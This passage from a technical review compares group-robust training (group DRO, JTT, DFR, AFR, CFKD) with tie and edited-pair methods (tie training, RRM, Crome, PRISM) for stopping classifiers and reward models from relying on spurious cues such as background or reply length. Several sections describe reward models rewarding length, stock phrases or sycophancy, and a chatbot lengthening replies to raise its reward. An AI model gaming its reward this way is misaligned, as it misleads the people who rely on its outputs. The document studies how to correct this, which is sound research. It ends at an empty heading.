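Strong regularization makes ordinary training less accurate on the worst group. When a network can't fit every training example, the average loss is lowest if the errors fall on the small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training images was 35.7% for ordinary training and 97.5% for group DRO. The paper claims that group DRO brings no improvement without extra regularization, which is true of CelebA but hard to reconcile with the 17-point gain on Waterbirds in the top row.

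Models also generalize less well on small groups. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where n<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and C is a setting to tune. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

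Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. The validation examples need group labels too, because the penalty, the stopping point and C are chosen by accuracy on the validation groups.

### Finding the exceptions from a model's mistakes

A model that relies on the background misclassifies the birds on the wrong background, so its mistakes can stand in for group labels. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) therefore trains a network for a limited number of epochs, T, and lists the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset that contains each listed example λ times and every other example once.

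The choice of T matters because a fully trained network makes no mistakes on its training data, so the list would be empty. If the first network trains too briefly, it gets nearly everything wrong, and the list is useless because it contains almost every image. Even a good list includes some images that are just difficult or have the wrong label, and the second network trains on those λ times as well.

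JTT needs no group labels on the training set, but it needs them on a smaller validation set to choose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group error. The paper calls these labels essential. If λ is 1, JTT is ordinary training, and a developer who tuned λ by average accuracy would probably end up near that value. So somebody still has to know what the cue is and label examples for it, though far fewer of them.

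Across four tasks, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It also did much better than a related method that reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, so keeping a fixed list seems to help.

### Retraining only the last layer

In an image classifier, all the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR) in 2022. DFR trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to held-out examples with equal numbers from each group (as described in Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023, *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by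 Automatic Feature Reweighting*).

Retraining the last layer on a balanced set can work because ordinary training often produces a network that represents the core feature but gives more weight to the cue. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, another is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 3. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the network answers "landbird" even though its bird feature was correct. In a balanced set, the background doesn't predict the label, so any weight on it only causes mistakes, and retraining shifts the weight to the bird feature.

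The best evidence for this account comes from *ProME*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Waterbirds in four ways. Average worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After they refitted the last layer of each network on balanced held-out data, all four averages were between 90.3% and 91.6%. The network that started at 69.0% reached 90.6%, so its features must already have contained most of what it needed to recognize the bird.

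DFR requires a person to label groups only in the held-out set. The groups must be equal in size, so the smallest one limits the others. A set with 20 waterbirds on land can contain only 80 images across the four groups.

Retraining the last layer fails when the frozen features don't separate the core feature from the cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested DFR on synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square was the core feature and the brightness of the background was the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. The study suggests that such simple features may be easier to separate in the network's earlier layers, which DFR leaves unchanged.

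DFR can also fail when the balanced set comes from the training data. The network has often memorized those examples, so the loss is already near zero and the last layer hardly changes. That happened in most of the reproducibility study's experiments, including the one with the squares, so it's hard to say how much of the failure there was due to the features. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect by fitting the last layer of the same network to either balanced training images or held-out images. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the training images and 92.5% with the held-out images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 on Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The drop on Waterbirds isn't always so large, since another 2025 comparison lists 90.2% for what appears to be the training-data version of DFR.

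### Reweighting without group labels

Qiu and colleagues combined the two ideas in automatic feature reweighting, or AFR. They train a network to convergence on 80% of the training data and use the other 20% to refit the last layer. Since the network hasn't seen those examples, it still makes mistakes on the exceptions among them, and there is no need to stop training early as in JTT. Each example i gets a weight

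$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where p̂<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, β corrects for classes of unequal size and γ sets how much the mistakes count. At γ = 4.4, an example with a p̂ of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one of the same class with a p̂ of 0.95. On Waterbirds this gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to balanced. A penalty keeps the new last layer near the old one, so that it doesn't sacrifice the majority groups.

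As in JTT, people supply group labels only for tuning, which in AFR means choosing the penalty strength, the stopping point and γ. AFR needs very few labels. On Waterbirds it came close to its best result with five labelled validation images, whereas DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than ordinary training. LaBonte and colleagues have since used selective last-layer finetuning to reduce the number of labels needed for last-layer retraining. AFR adds an average of 6% to the time of ordinary training, compared with 205% for JTT.

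AFR works less well on CelebA. Blond men have the lowest accuracy there, but the group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large and gets most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best possible weighting from the first model's predictions and the class labels, and even that could not balance the groups. Retraining the last layer on the same data with true group labels reached about 86% worst-group accuracy, compared with AFR's 82.0%. A model's mistakes therefore don't always contain enough information to replace group labels.

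### What the early methods achieved and cost

The next table shows results that Qiu and colleagues collected in 2023, with worst-group accuracy before the slash and average accuracy after it. Most of the figures come from the methods' own papers, so small differences mean little. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the cue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. In the chest X-ray task, a network detects pneumonia, and the cue is which of two collections an image came from.

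| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | AFR | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 90.4 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 73.4 / 81.4 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.7 / 89.8 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
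| Chest X-rays | 4.4 / 95.3 | 52.3 / 64.2 | 56.0 / 70.1 | – | 59.8 / 64.2 |

On the first four tasks, every method gained more in the worst group than it lost on average, and the average loss was usually between one and five points. The average loss was much larger on the X-rays, where DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 59.8% but lowered average accuracy by 31 points from 95.3%. These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show how a model would do if the cue kept predicting the label as it did in training. A hospital that expects this to continue would lose a lot of accuracy by switching to DFR, but the 95.3% is misleading if the link between collection and diagnosis might break.

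### Newer methods

ProME, from August 2026, builds on DFR's idea that an ordinary network's features are better than its last layer. Wang and colleagues train a network for a few epochs and compute the average feature vector of each class. They then compute a margin for each training example, which is how much closer it is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. The half with the smaller margins should contain most of the exceptions. They continue training with a penalty on differences between the two halves, as in invariant risk minimization. Finally, they refit the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data with group labels, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

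ProME needs no human group labels for the training set, but it trains its last layer on the validation set's group labels rather than using them only to tune settings. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The paper lists 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1% for DFR, which uses the same kind of labels, but it takes those figures from earlier work instead of rerunning DFR under the same conditions. It doesn't report how much ProME lowers average accuracy.

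The paper's controlled experiments suggest that the split into halves contributes little once the last layer is refitted. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.9% to 73.0% before refitting, but after refitting the two versions scored 90.3% and 90.7%. Choosing among several saved networks helped more, at least on CelebA, where it raised the result from 86.9% with a single network to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

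Group DRO prepares a model for changes in the proportions of the groups, but it assumes that each group will look the same at test time as it did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this assumption in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They changed CelebA so that the blond men in the training set never wore glasses and those in the test set always did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%. The group labels hid this weakness because they recorded hair colour and gender but not glasses.

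One method adds a step to group DRO. Before each update, the algorithm shifts the example's feature vector a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the network on the shifted version. The maximum distance is ε/√n<sub>g</sub>, where n<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples in the group, so it is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This accounts for the greater uncertainty about what a small group looks like. A person must still label the group of every training example.

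On the changed CelebA, the method raised worst-group accuracy to 72.1%, with average accuracy about one point lower than group DRO's. On the original version, Jo and colleagues report 90.4% in the worst group and 92.7% on average, both slightly better than group DRO. The method recovers less than half of the accuracy lost because of the glasses, which is perhaps as much as one could expect from shifts that use no information about glasses.

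### A harder test

Most of these results come from datasets with at least dozens of minority examples and with validation sets that represent every group. The reproducibility study, from April 2026, removed both advantages. For four of its five image datasets, it used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and each minority group had only eight training images and two validation images. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the versions in which the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time in both classes, and for an unmodified medical dataset of ovarian follicles.

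| Task | Cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

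The study tested the two older methods under unfavorable conditions. It refitted DFR's last layer on training images, usually 32 of them, and applied group DRO to networks that had already finished ordinary training. The low figures therefore don't contradict the earlier papers, but they show how much those papers' results depend on having enough examples. DFR did best on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network had not yet fitted them all.

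Worst-group accuracy can also rise while accuracy in other groups falls. On the squares, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but the average over the four groups rose only from 51.1% to 61.3%. Since no group scored below 50.3%, average accuracy in the two majority groups, which had been nearly perfect, must have fallen to 72% or less.

The last column shows counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, which had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets in the study. A program edits each image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training set with its old label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but the study used a second network trained on balanced data, so the results show only what nearly correct feedback could achieve. Even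 so, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% on another version of the tissue dataset, and the study could not find out why.

### Groups that someone can identify and that are not empty

With group DRO and DFR, people identify the groups directly. JTT and AFR mostly use a model's mistakes as a proxy for the groups, and people label only enough examples to choose the settings. XRM infers groups from a similar proxy, without any human group labels. Wang and colleagues list it at 88.1% on Waterbirds when combined with group DRO.

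A proxy for human labels can pick out the wrong feature. The reproducibility study tried to replace human labels with labels from SpRAy, a tool that makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each of a network's decisions and then clusters the heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness. For the watermark, only 20% of the images SpRAy placed in one minority group belonged there. For gender, it gave no usable labels and often sorted the photographs by background colour instead. On one version of the tissue dataset, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with the true labels and 38.6% with SpRAy's, which was lower than with no correction.

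Identifying groups also becomes harder as the number of known cues grows. Two classes and one cue with two values make four groups, but two classes and ten such cues make 2,048. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so the average group would have between two and three images, and many would have none.

All four of the early methods fail when a group has no training examples. If every waterbird in the training data were on water and every landbird on land, group DRO would have no loss to compute for the missing groups, and DFR could not build a balanced set. JTT and AFR would have no exceptions to upweight, because a network could classify every training image correctly from the background alone. CFKD can still help, since it creates the missing images, but only if the teacher can tell that a gull is still a gull when the lake behind it is replaced with a forest.

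## How can ties and edited pairs express an invariance?

A developer who wants a chatbot to ignore length can add pairs made for that purpose, much as CFKD adds edited images, instead of waiting for short accurate replies and long inaccurate ones to turn up in the data. A pair's effect on the model depends on how its two replies differ and how the pair is labeled.

An ordinary strict comparison doesn't show why one reply was preferred, so training on it can reward length along with accuracy. If the two replies are equally long, length can't explain the preference. An editor can make such a pair by inserting a factual error into a good reply without changing its length. Training on this pair raises the weight on accuracy but does little to stop the model from using length elsewhere.

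When the longer reply loses a comparison, this shows that quality matters more than length, but not that length has no value. The model from the earlier example, with a weight of 0.181 on accuracy and 0.048 on length, already ranks such a pair correctly if the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter. Training on the pair still lowers the weight on length, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With enough pairs like this, the weight becomes negative and the model penalizes long replies.

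A tie between two equally accurate replies of different lengths is a stricter requirement, because their scores must be equal. This is the definition of invariance, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), applied to two values of the cue. If the score is a weighted sum, the weight on length must then be zero. A neural network could give a 50-word and a 500-word reply equal scores and still favor 200-word replies, so it needs ties at many lengths.

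### Putting a tie into the loss

The loss functions for DPO and reward models expect a winner. Moya and colleagues supply one by tossing a coin, and they call the method tie training. If the model's scores for the two replies differ by z, the average loss over the two possible labels is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the gap z between the two responses' scores is 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. It rises to 0.81 at a gap of 1 in either direction. The developer only has to add the pairs to the dataset, without changing the training code.

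The coin toss also explains what ties do to the weights. In a set of ties, the nominal winner is longer as often as it is shorter, so its average lead in length is zero. Its lead in accuracy is zero in every pair. Ties therefore add nothing to the pull of μ. They do add to the push-back from Σ, but only in the entry for length:

$$\Sigma^{\text{tie}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&T\end{pmatrix}$$

Here T is the average squared difference in length between tied replies. If a fraction α of the training pairs are strict comparisons and the rest are ties, the two forces balance when

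$$\big(\alpha\Sigma+(1-\alpha)\Sigma^{\text{tie}}\big)\,\tilde\theta=\frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The table uses the earlier case, where winners lead by 0.10 in accuracy and 0.06 in length. It shows the weights, multiplied by β, after a developer replaces a quarter of the training pairs with another kind. The strict comparisons in the second and third rows have the same average lead and spread in accuracy as the originals. In the third row, the relation between length and accuracy is reversed, and winners are shorter by 0.06.

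| A quarter of the training pairs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons, as before | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Comparisons of equally long replies | 0.186 | 0.045 |
| Comparisons with length reversed | 0.196 | 0.021 |
| Ties with T = 1 | 0.186 | 0.034 |
| Ties with T = 5 | 0.194 | 0.016 |

Ties work better when the tied replies differ greatly in length. Reversed comparisons are more effective than ties with the same spread in length, but a developer can add too many. When they make up half of the training set, the weight on length is exactly zero, and at three quarters it falls below zero, to −0.021. Exact ties can't overshoot in this way because they can only move the weight toward zero.

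The weight on accuracy rises toward 0.200, the value a model would learn without access to length. Moya and colleagues call this decontamination. In their simulation with five core features and five cues, adding ties reduced the distance to the solution learned without the cues to about a fifth of its original value.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 in the same paper has three parts. The first states that ties reduce reliance on the cues:

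$$\|\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\|_{\Sigma^{\text{mix}}_{ss}}\le\|\tilde\theta_{s}\|_{\Sigma_{ss}},\qquad \|v\|_A=\sqrt{v^\top A v}$$

For a single cue, each side equals the absolute value of the weight multiplied by the typical difference in the cue between two replies. In the example with T = 5, that product falls from 0.048 to 0.023.

The proof relies on the small-gap approximation and on an extra condition stated in full only in the appendix. With several cues, some sets of ties could increase the model's reliance on some of the cues through correlations among them, and the condition excludes such sets. With one cue, the condition isn't needed, and the balance equation gives the exact ratio of the new weight to the old one, αv/(αv + (1 − α)T), where v is the part of the cue's average squared difference that the core features don't predict. In the example, v is 0.84 and the ratio is 0.335.

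A corollary gives a simpler bound for cases where the cues all vary equally and independently of one another. If λ is their average squared difference in the strict comparisons, then

$$\frac{\|\tilde\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\|}{\|\tilde\theta_{s}\|}\le\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda+(1-\alpha)T}$$

With λ = 1 and T = 5, the bound is 0.375 when a quarter of the pairs are ties and 0.167 when half are. It reaches zero only when there are no strict comparisons, so adding ties shrinks a cue's weight without fully removing it. In simulations with 8,000 pairs and the same fivefold ratio, the measured reduction followed this formula.

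The second part of the theorem limits the harm from a change in the cue, assuming that winners' average lead in the core features stays the same. For a single cue, the change moves the model's average score gap by no more than it would without ties. The third part bounds the total error in deployment and again splits the bound into a shift part and an estimation part. The paper labels the shift part "reduced", but the proof doesn't show that it is smaller than before, and it may not be if length still helps predict the winners.

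### Tests with ties made by a program

Moya and colleagues then tested ties on models the theory doesn't cover. In the neural-network experiment described earlier, they made each tie by copying an item, reversing the sign of all its cues before scrambling the features, and labelling the pair at random. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy on the reversed-cue test rose from about 25% to about 70%.

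The team also measured the gap in accuracy between pairs where the cue agreed with quality and pairs where it opposed it. The gap fell from about 70 percentage points to about 45, so the network still relied heavily on the cue. A 45-point gap allows at most 55% accuracy on the opposed pairs, which is consistent with the earlier 70% accuracy only if the two results come from different training runs. The gap was measured on networks trained on 50,000 pairs, and the 70% presumably comes from one of the larger sets of up to 128,000. Ties made little visible difference when the training set was small.

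For the hotel task, the program searched for two hotels of nearly equal value to the user. It gave one the best possible cues, such as a new building and a large lobby, and the other the worst, choosing at random which got which. It then chose the winner at random. These ties made up 30% of the training pairs. For comparison, the team also made uninformative ties, in which the cues followed each hotel's value as in the ordinary data, and mixtures of the two kinds. The table shows how often the small Llama model chose the better hotel.

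| Training pairs | Cues as in training | Cues unrelated to value | Cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict comparisons only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

Informative ties raised accuracy with reversed cues by 22.5 points without lowering accuracy on the ordinary test. But uninformative ties, which have little contrast in the cues, produced more than half of that gain and nearly all of the gain with unrelated cues (last row). Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels on close pairs act as a weak general restraint on the model. If so, some of the improvement has little to do with teaching the model which features to ignore.

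The best model had not become invariant either, since an invariant model would score about the same in all three columns. It scored lowest with unrelated cues, as one would expect if it still used the cues a little. When cues are unrelated to value, a slightly worse hotel can have a much larger lobby, so even a small weight on the cues can change the answer. When the cues exactly reverse a hotel's value, two hotels of similar value also have similar cues, so a small weight rarely changes the answer.

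### When a tie hides a difference in quality

All of this assumes that tied replies are equally good. It is hard to lengthen a reply without changing its quality, because the extra words usually either add information or waste the reader's time.

The balance equation can show the effect of a hidden difference. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of the pairs are ties with T = 5, but that the tied replies also differ in accuracy, by about a fifth as much as they differ in length.

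| Hidden difference in accuracy | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.194 | 0.016 |
| Unrelated to length | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| The longer reply is more accurate | 0.193 | −0.008 |
| The longer reply is less accurate | 0.185 | 0.040 |

A hidden difference unrelated to length is fairly harmless. It lowers the weight on accuracy, because the worse reply sometimes wins the coin toss, but the ties still remove most of the weight on length.

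The last two rows are more worrying. If the longer reply is better and the developer calls the pair a tie, the model can score the replies equally only by penalizing length enough to offset the better content. As more of these ties are added, its penalty per unit of length would approach a fifth of its reward per unit of accuracy. If the longer reply is instead padded and slightly worse, the model can equalize the scores by rewarding length, so the ties undo little of the original bias.

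In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, imperfect ties still suppressed the cues and brought the core weights closer to the solution learned without cues. However, the hidden differences in quality were independent of the cues and small, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the cues. The hotel ties were imperfect in the same harmless way, because the program assigned the good and bad cues at random. Neither experiment tested what happens when an editor's longer versions are consistently better or worse. Moya and colleagues leave open how much mismatch in quality tie training can tolerate.

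### Replies to the wrong question

One way to avoid the problem is to compare two replies that are both useless. *RRM* (robust reward model; Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) takes replies from one prompt and attaches them to another, then labels the new pairs by rule. A reply written for the prompt beats one that wasn't, and two replies written for other prompts tie. Nobody has to name a cue, edit a reply or make a new judgement.

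The procedure starts with an ordinary comparison and draws two others at random, whose four replies are off-topic for the first prompt. Pairing each of these four with each of the two original replies gives eight strict comparisons, and pairing them with one another gives six ties. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on about 700,000 comparisons, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. They then trained the robust model on the original and retained pairs together, 2.4 million in all.

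Both reward models were versions of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. On RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response, the new pairs raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The largest gain was on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team also used each reward model to choose training pairs for a chatbot. Replies averaged 1,723 characters with the robust reward model, compared with 2,416 with the other, and the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.5% rather than 33.5%.

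The ties contributed little to this. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose slightly from 8.31 to 8.44. Moya and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason. Before filtering, the off-topic losers come from the same mix of long and short replies as the on-topic winners. Neither side is longer on average, and length is unrelated to being on topic, so these strict comparisons reduce the weight on length much as ties do. The filter should strengthen the effect because it keeps the off-topic replies that the first model rated too highly, many of which probably had the cues that model relied on.

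A test with a planted cue supports this account. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning replies in the original data and retrained both kinds of reward model. They then added the phrase at random to some of a chatbot's replies and used each model to pick the best of 8 or 64 replies. The robust model picked replies with the phrase less often than the ordinary model, although the method makes no reference to the phrase.

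The method can work only on cues that stay with a reply when it is moved to a new prompt, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. It mostly doesn't work on sycophancy, because whether a reply agrees with the user depends on what the user said. The rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore these cues in normal replies. A flexible network could learn to ignore length when both replies are off-topic but still reward it when both are relevant.

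### Editing quality instead of the cue

Developers can also specify what should count and leave the cues unnamed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, call their version of this Crome. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, in four steps:

1. Gemini lists five attributes that make a response good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while trying to keep the rest unchanged. The better version wins the resulting comparison.
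3. A program attaches pairs of original or rewritten answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model filters the new pairs, keeping those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties in the third step correct a side effect of the rewriting. When Gemini makes an answer clearer, it may also make the answer longer, so the edited comparison rewards both changes. Under an unrelated question, the same two answers still differ in length, but clarity no longer helps either of them. Labelling that pair a tie discourages the model from using length. These ties use the loss given above, which is the average over two coin-toss labels.

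The original comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, although Srivastava and colleagues describe the set as human preference data. The table compares three reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read both answers together. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with changes that should mostly preserve meaning, such as extra spaces around punctuation or irrelevant comments in code. Srivastava's team rebuilt reWordBench from its published description.

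| Reward model | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

Choosing by accuracy on held-out pairs would again have favored a less robust model.

Crome's advantage may come partly from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer good, which the other two models didn't receive. When Srivastava and colleagues used the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT to write the edits, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Both scores were still better than RRM's, but the lead on RewardBench was about half as large. The researchers argue that this result shows the method itself is strong, but it also shows that the choice of editor matters a good deal.

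Crome did worse with edited comparisons and no ties than in any version with ties, which fits the small effect of equal-length comparisons in the two-feature example. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench. Another kind of tie gave the best result on reWordBench. For these ties, Gemini rewrites the losing answer to make its content as good as the winner's while trying to keep the losing answer's style. A third kind paired an answer with a paraphrase.

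The last two kinds can hide differences in quality. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content, and they found that the rewritten losers didn't fully match the winners. They cite earlier work in which language models made unrequested changes while editing, such as making the tone more formal or dropping HTML tags. The rewritten losers still did best on reWordBench, which suggests that somewhat faulty ties can be useful.

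### Penalizing measured cues

If a developer can measure a cue, it is possible to discourage its use without any new pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* introduced such a method in October 2025 under the name PRISM. A program counts the length of each response and the variety of its vocabulary. GPT-4o rates other features, such as sycophancy, on a scale from 0 to 10. PRISM then changes the reward model's loss to

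$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r-\lambda_1 K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

where Δr is the winner's lead in reward, Φ<sub>j</sub> is the measured value of cue j, and K is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the two responses are in their cues:

$$K=\sum_j a_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

The weights a<sub>j</sub> add up to 1, and ω<sub>j</sub> sets how large a difference in cue j counts as large.

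K comes from a theory of group-invariant kernels. A kernel measures similarity, and a group-invariant kernel compares two responses by averaging over every way of lengthening them, changing their tone and so on. Making one response longer therefore doesn't change the average. The average takes too much computation to calculate, and unlike it, the K in the loss falls as the responses' lengths move apart.

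In training, the first term pushes the model to give the preferred response a slightly larger lead when the two responses have similar cues. The cues can't explain the preference in these pairs, so it makes sense to give the pairs more influence. The effect is small, though, because PRISM never sets λ<sub>1</sub> above 0.1, which increases the update from a pair with equal rewards by at most 5%.

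The second term, which penalizes any correlation between reward and a cue, probably has more effect than the first, but zero correlation is not the same as invariance. If accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.4, a model that scores only accuracy will give rewards that also correlate with length at 0.4. It could bring that correlation to zero only by penalizing length. The choice of features makes this worse, because the cues that GPT-4o rates include creativity and helpfulness, and a reward model's scores should presumably correlate with helpfulness.

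PRISM did well on average. A version built on Llama-3 8B scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model and 87.0% for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can tell subtle errors from differences in style, a Llama-3.1 version averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best method. Its rewards on this benchmark had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length.

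RM-Bench also includes something close to a reversed-cue test. The better response has the more elaborate style in its easy comparisons, and the worse response does in its hard ones. PRISM scored 90.6% on the easy comparisons but 46.9% on the hard ones, below both chance and the 53.0% scored by another model in the table. Although PRISM had a near-zero correlation with three measured cues, it evidently still relied on style in some other form.

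### Who decides that a pair is a tie

No person in these experiments judged two responses equally good. Moya and colleagues' program had access to each hotel's true value. Rules labelled the off-topic pairs in RRM and Crome, and Gemini made the edits that changed quality. PRISM used GPT-4o to measure some of the cues. People did judge some of the original comparisons in RRM's training data, but more than 40% of the pairs in its sources came from UltraFeedback, which an AI model labelled. These studies therefore don't test whether human annotators would supply the right pairs.

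Common practice may remove the pairs that would be most useful as ties. The project that assembled RRM's training data deleted pairs with similar scores, where scores were available, because their labels were more likely to be wrong. This is sensible for strict comparisons, but some of the deleted pairs could have served as ties.

It also matters whether people choose the winner or it is assigned at random. In the earlier example, two groups of judges made ordinary comparisons that looked identical, although one group slightly liked long replies and the other ignored length. Suppose a developer shows both groups equally accurate replies that differ in length by about 2.2 units, which corresponds to T = 5, and requires them to choose. The judges who ignore length will pick the longer reply half the time, and adding their choices to the data will lower the weight on length from 0.048 to 0.016.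 The other group will pick it about 53% of the time, and the weight will stay at 0.048. The new pairs can therefore distinguish the two groups, but it takes more than a thousand judgements to tell 53% from 50%.

If judges can answer "tie", someone with such a slight preference for length may well do so. Deciding the tie by coin toss then removes that preference from the data, so the model learns to ignore length even though the judge is still slightly swayed by it.

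## How do the two approaches compare on the same task?

Group-robust training changes how much each existing example counts, while ties and edited pairs add examples that the data lacked. How well either works depends on how often the cue already predicts the wrong preference in the training data.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of waterbirds and 500 of landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950 of the 1,000. If each of the 50 exceptions counts 19 times, the exceptions carry as much weight as the rest, and the background no longer predicts the label. But putting half the weight on 50 photographs reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190 (by the usual formula, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). The set still has only about 25 images of waterbirds on land, which a large network can memorize.

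Now suppose the background matches the bird in all 1,000 examples. Reweighting the examples can't help, because the background predicts the label perfectly under any weights. An editor can still cut out a bird, paste it onto the other background, and require the model to give the same answer for both versions. In principle, one such pair is enough for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, but a neural network needs more.

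Editing also works when there are 50 exceptions. Moving every bird to the opposite background gives 2,000 photographs, with 500 in each of the four groups, so weights are unnecessary.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes a similar case for CFKD, the method that adds edited images after a teacher has checked them. Editing can make a small group as varied as the majority, while upweighting adds no variety. Groups also shrink quickly as the number of cues grows. If two independent cues each mislead in 5% of the photographs, both mislead in only two or three of 1,000, and each of those would need 361 times the weight of a photograph in which neither does to balance the two groups. Editing can produce that combination from any photograph, but only if each cue can be changed without changing anything else, which is easy for pasted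 birds and much harder for faces.

The two approaches also have different goals. Group methods aim for accuracy in every group, while training on pairs aims for equal outputs within each pair. A model whose score is 2 × bird + 0.5 × background, with each feature equal to +1 or −1, classifies all four groups correctly, but a gull's score still drops from 2.5 to 1.5 when the lake behind it becomes a forest. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that high worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that a network's inner layers have become invariant. The difference matters more for a reward model than for a bird classifier, because a chatbot trained to raise its reward can keep lengthening its replies if length has any weight.

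### A few edited pairs against group methods

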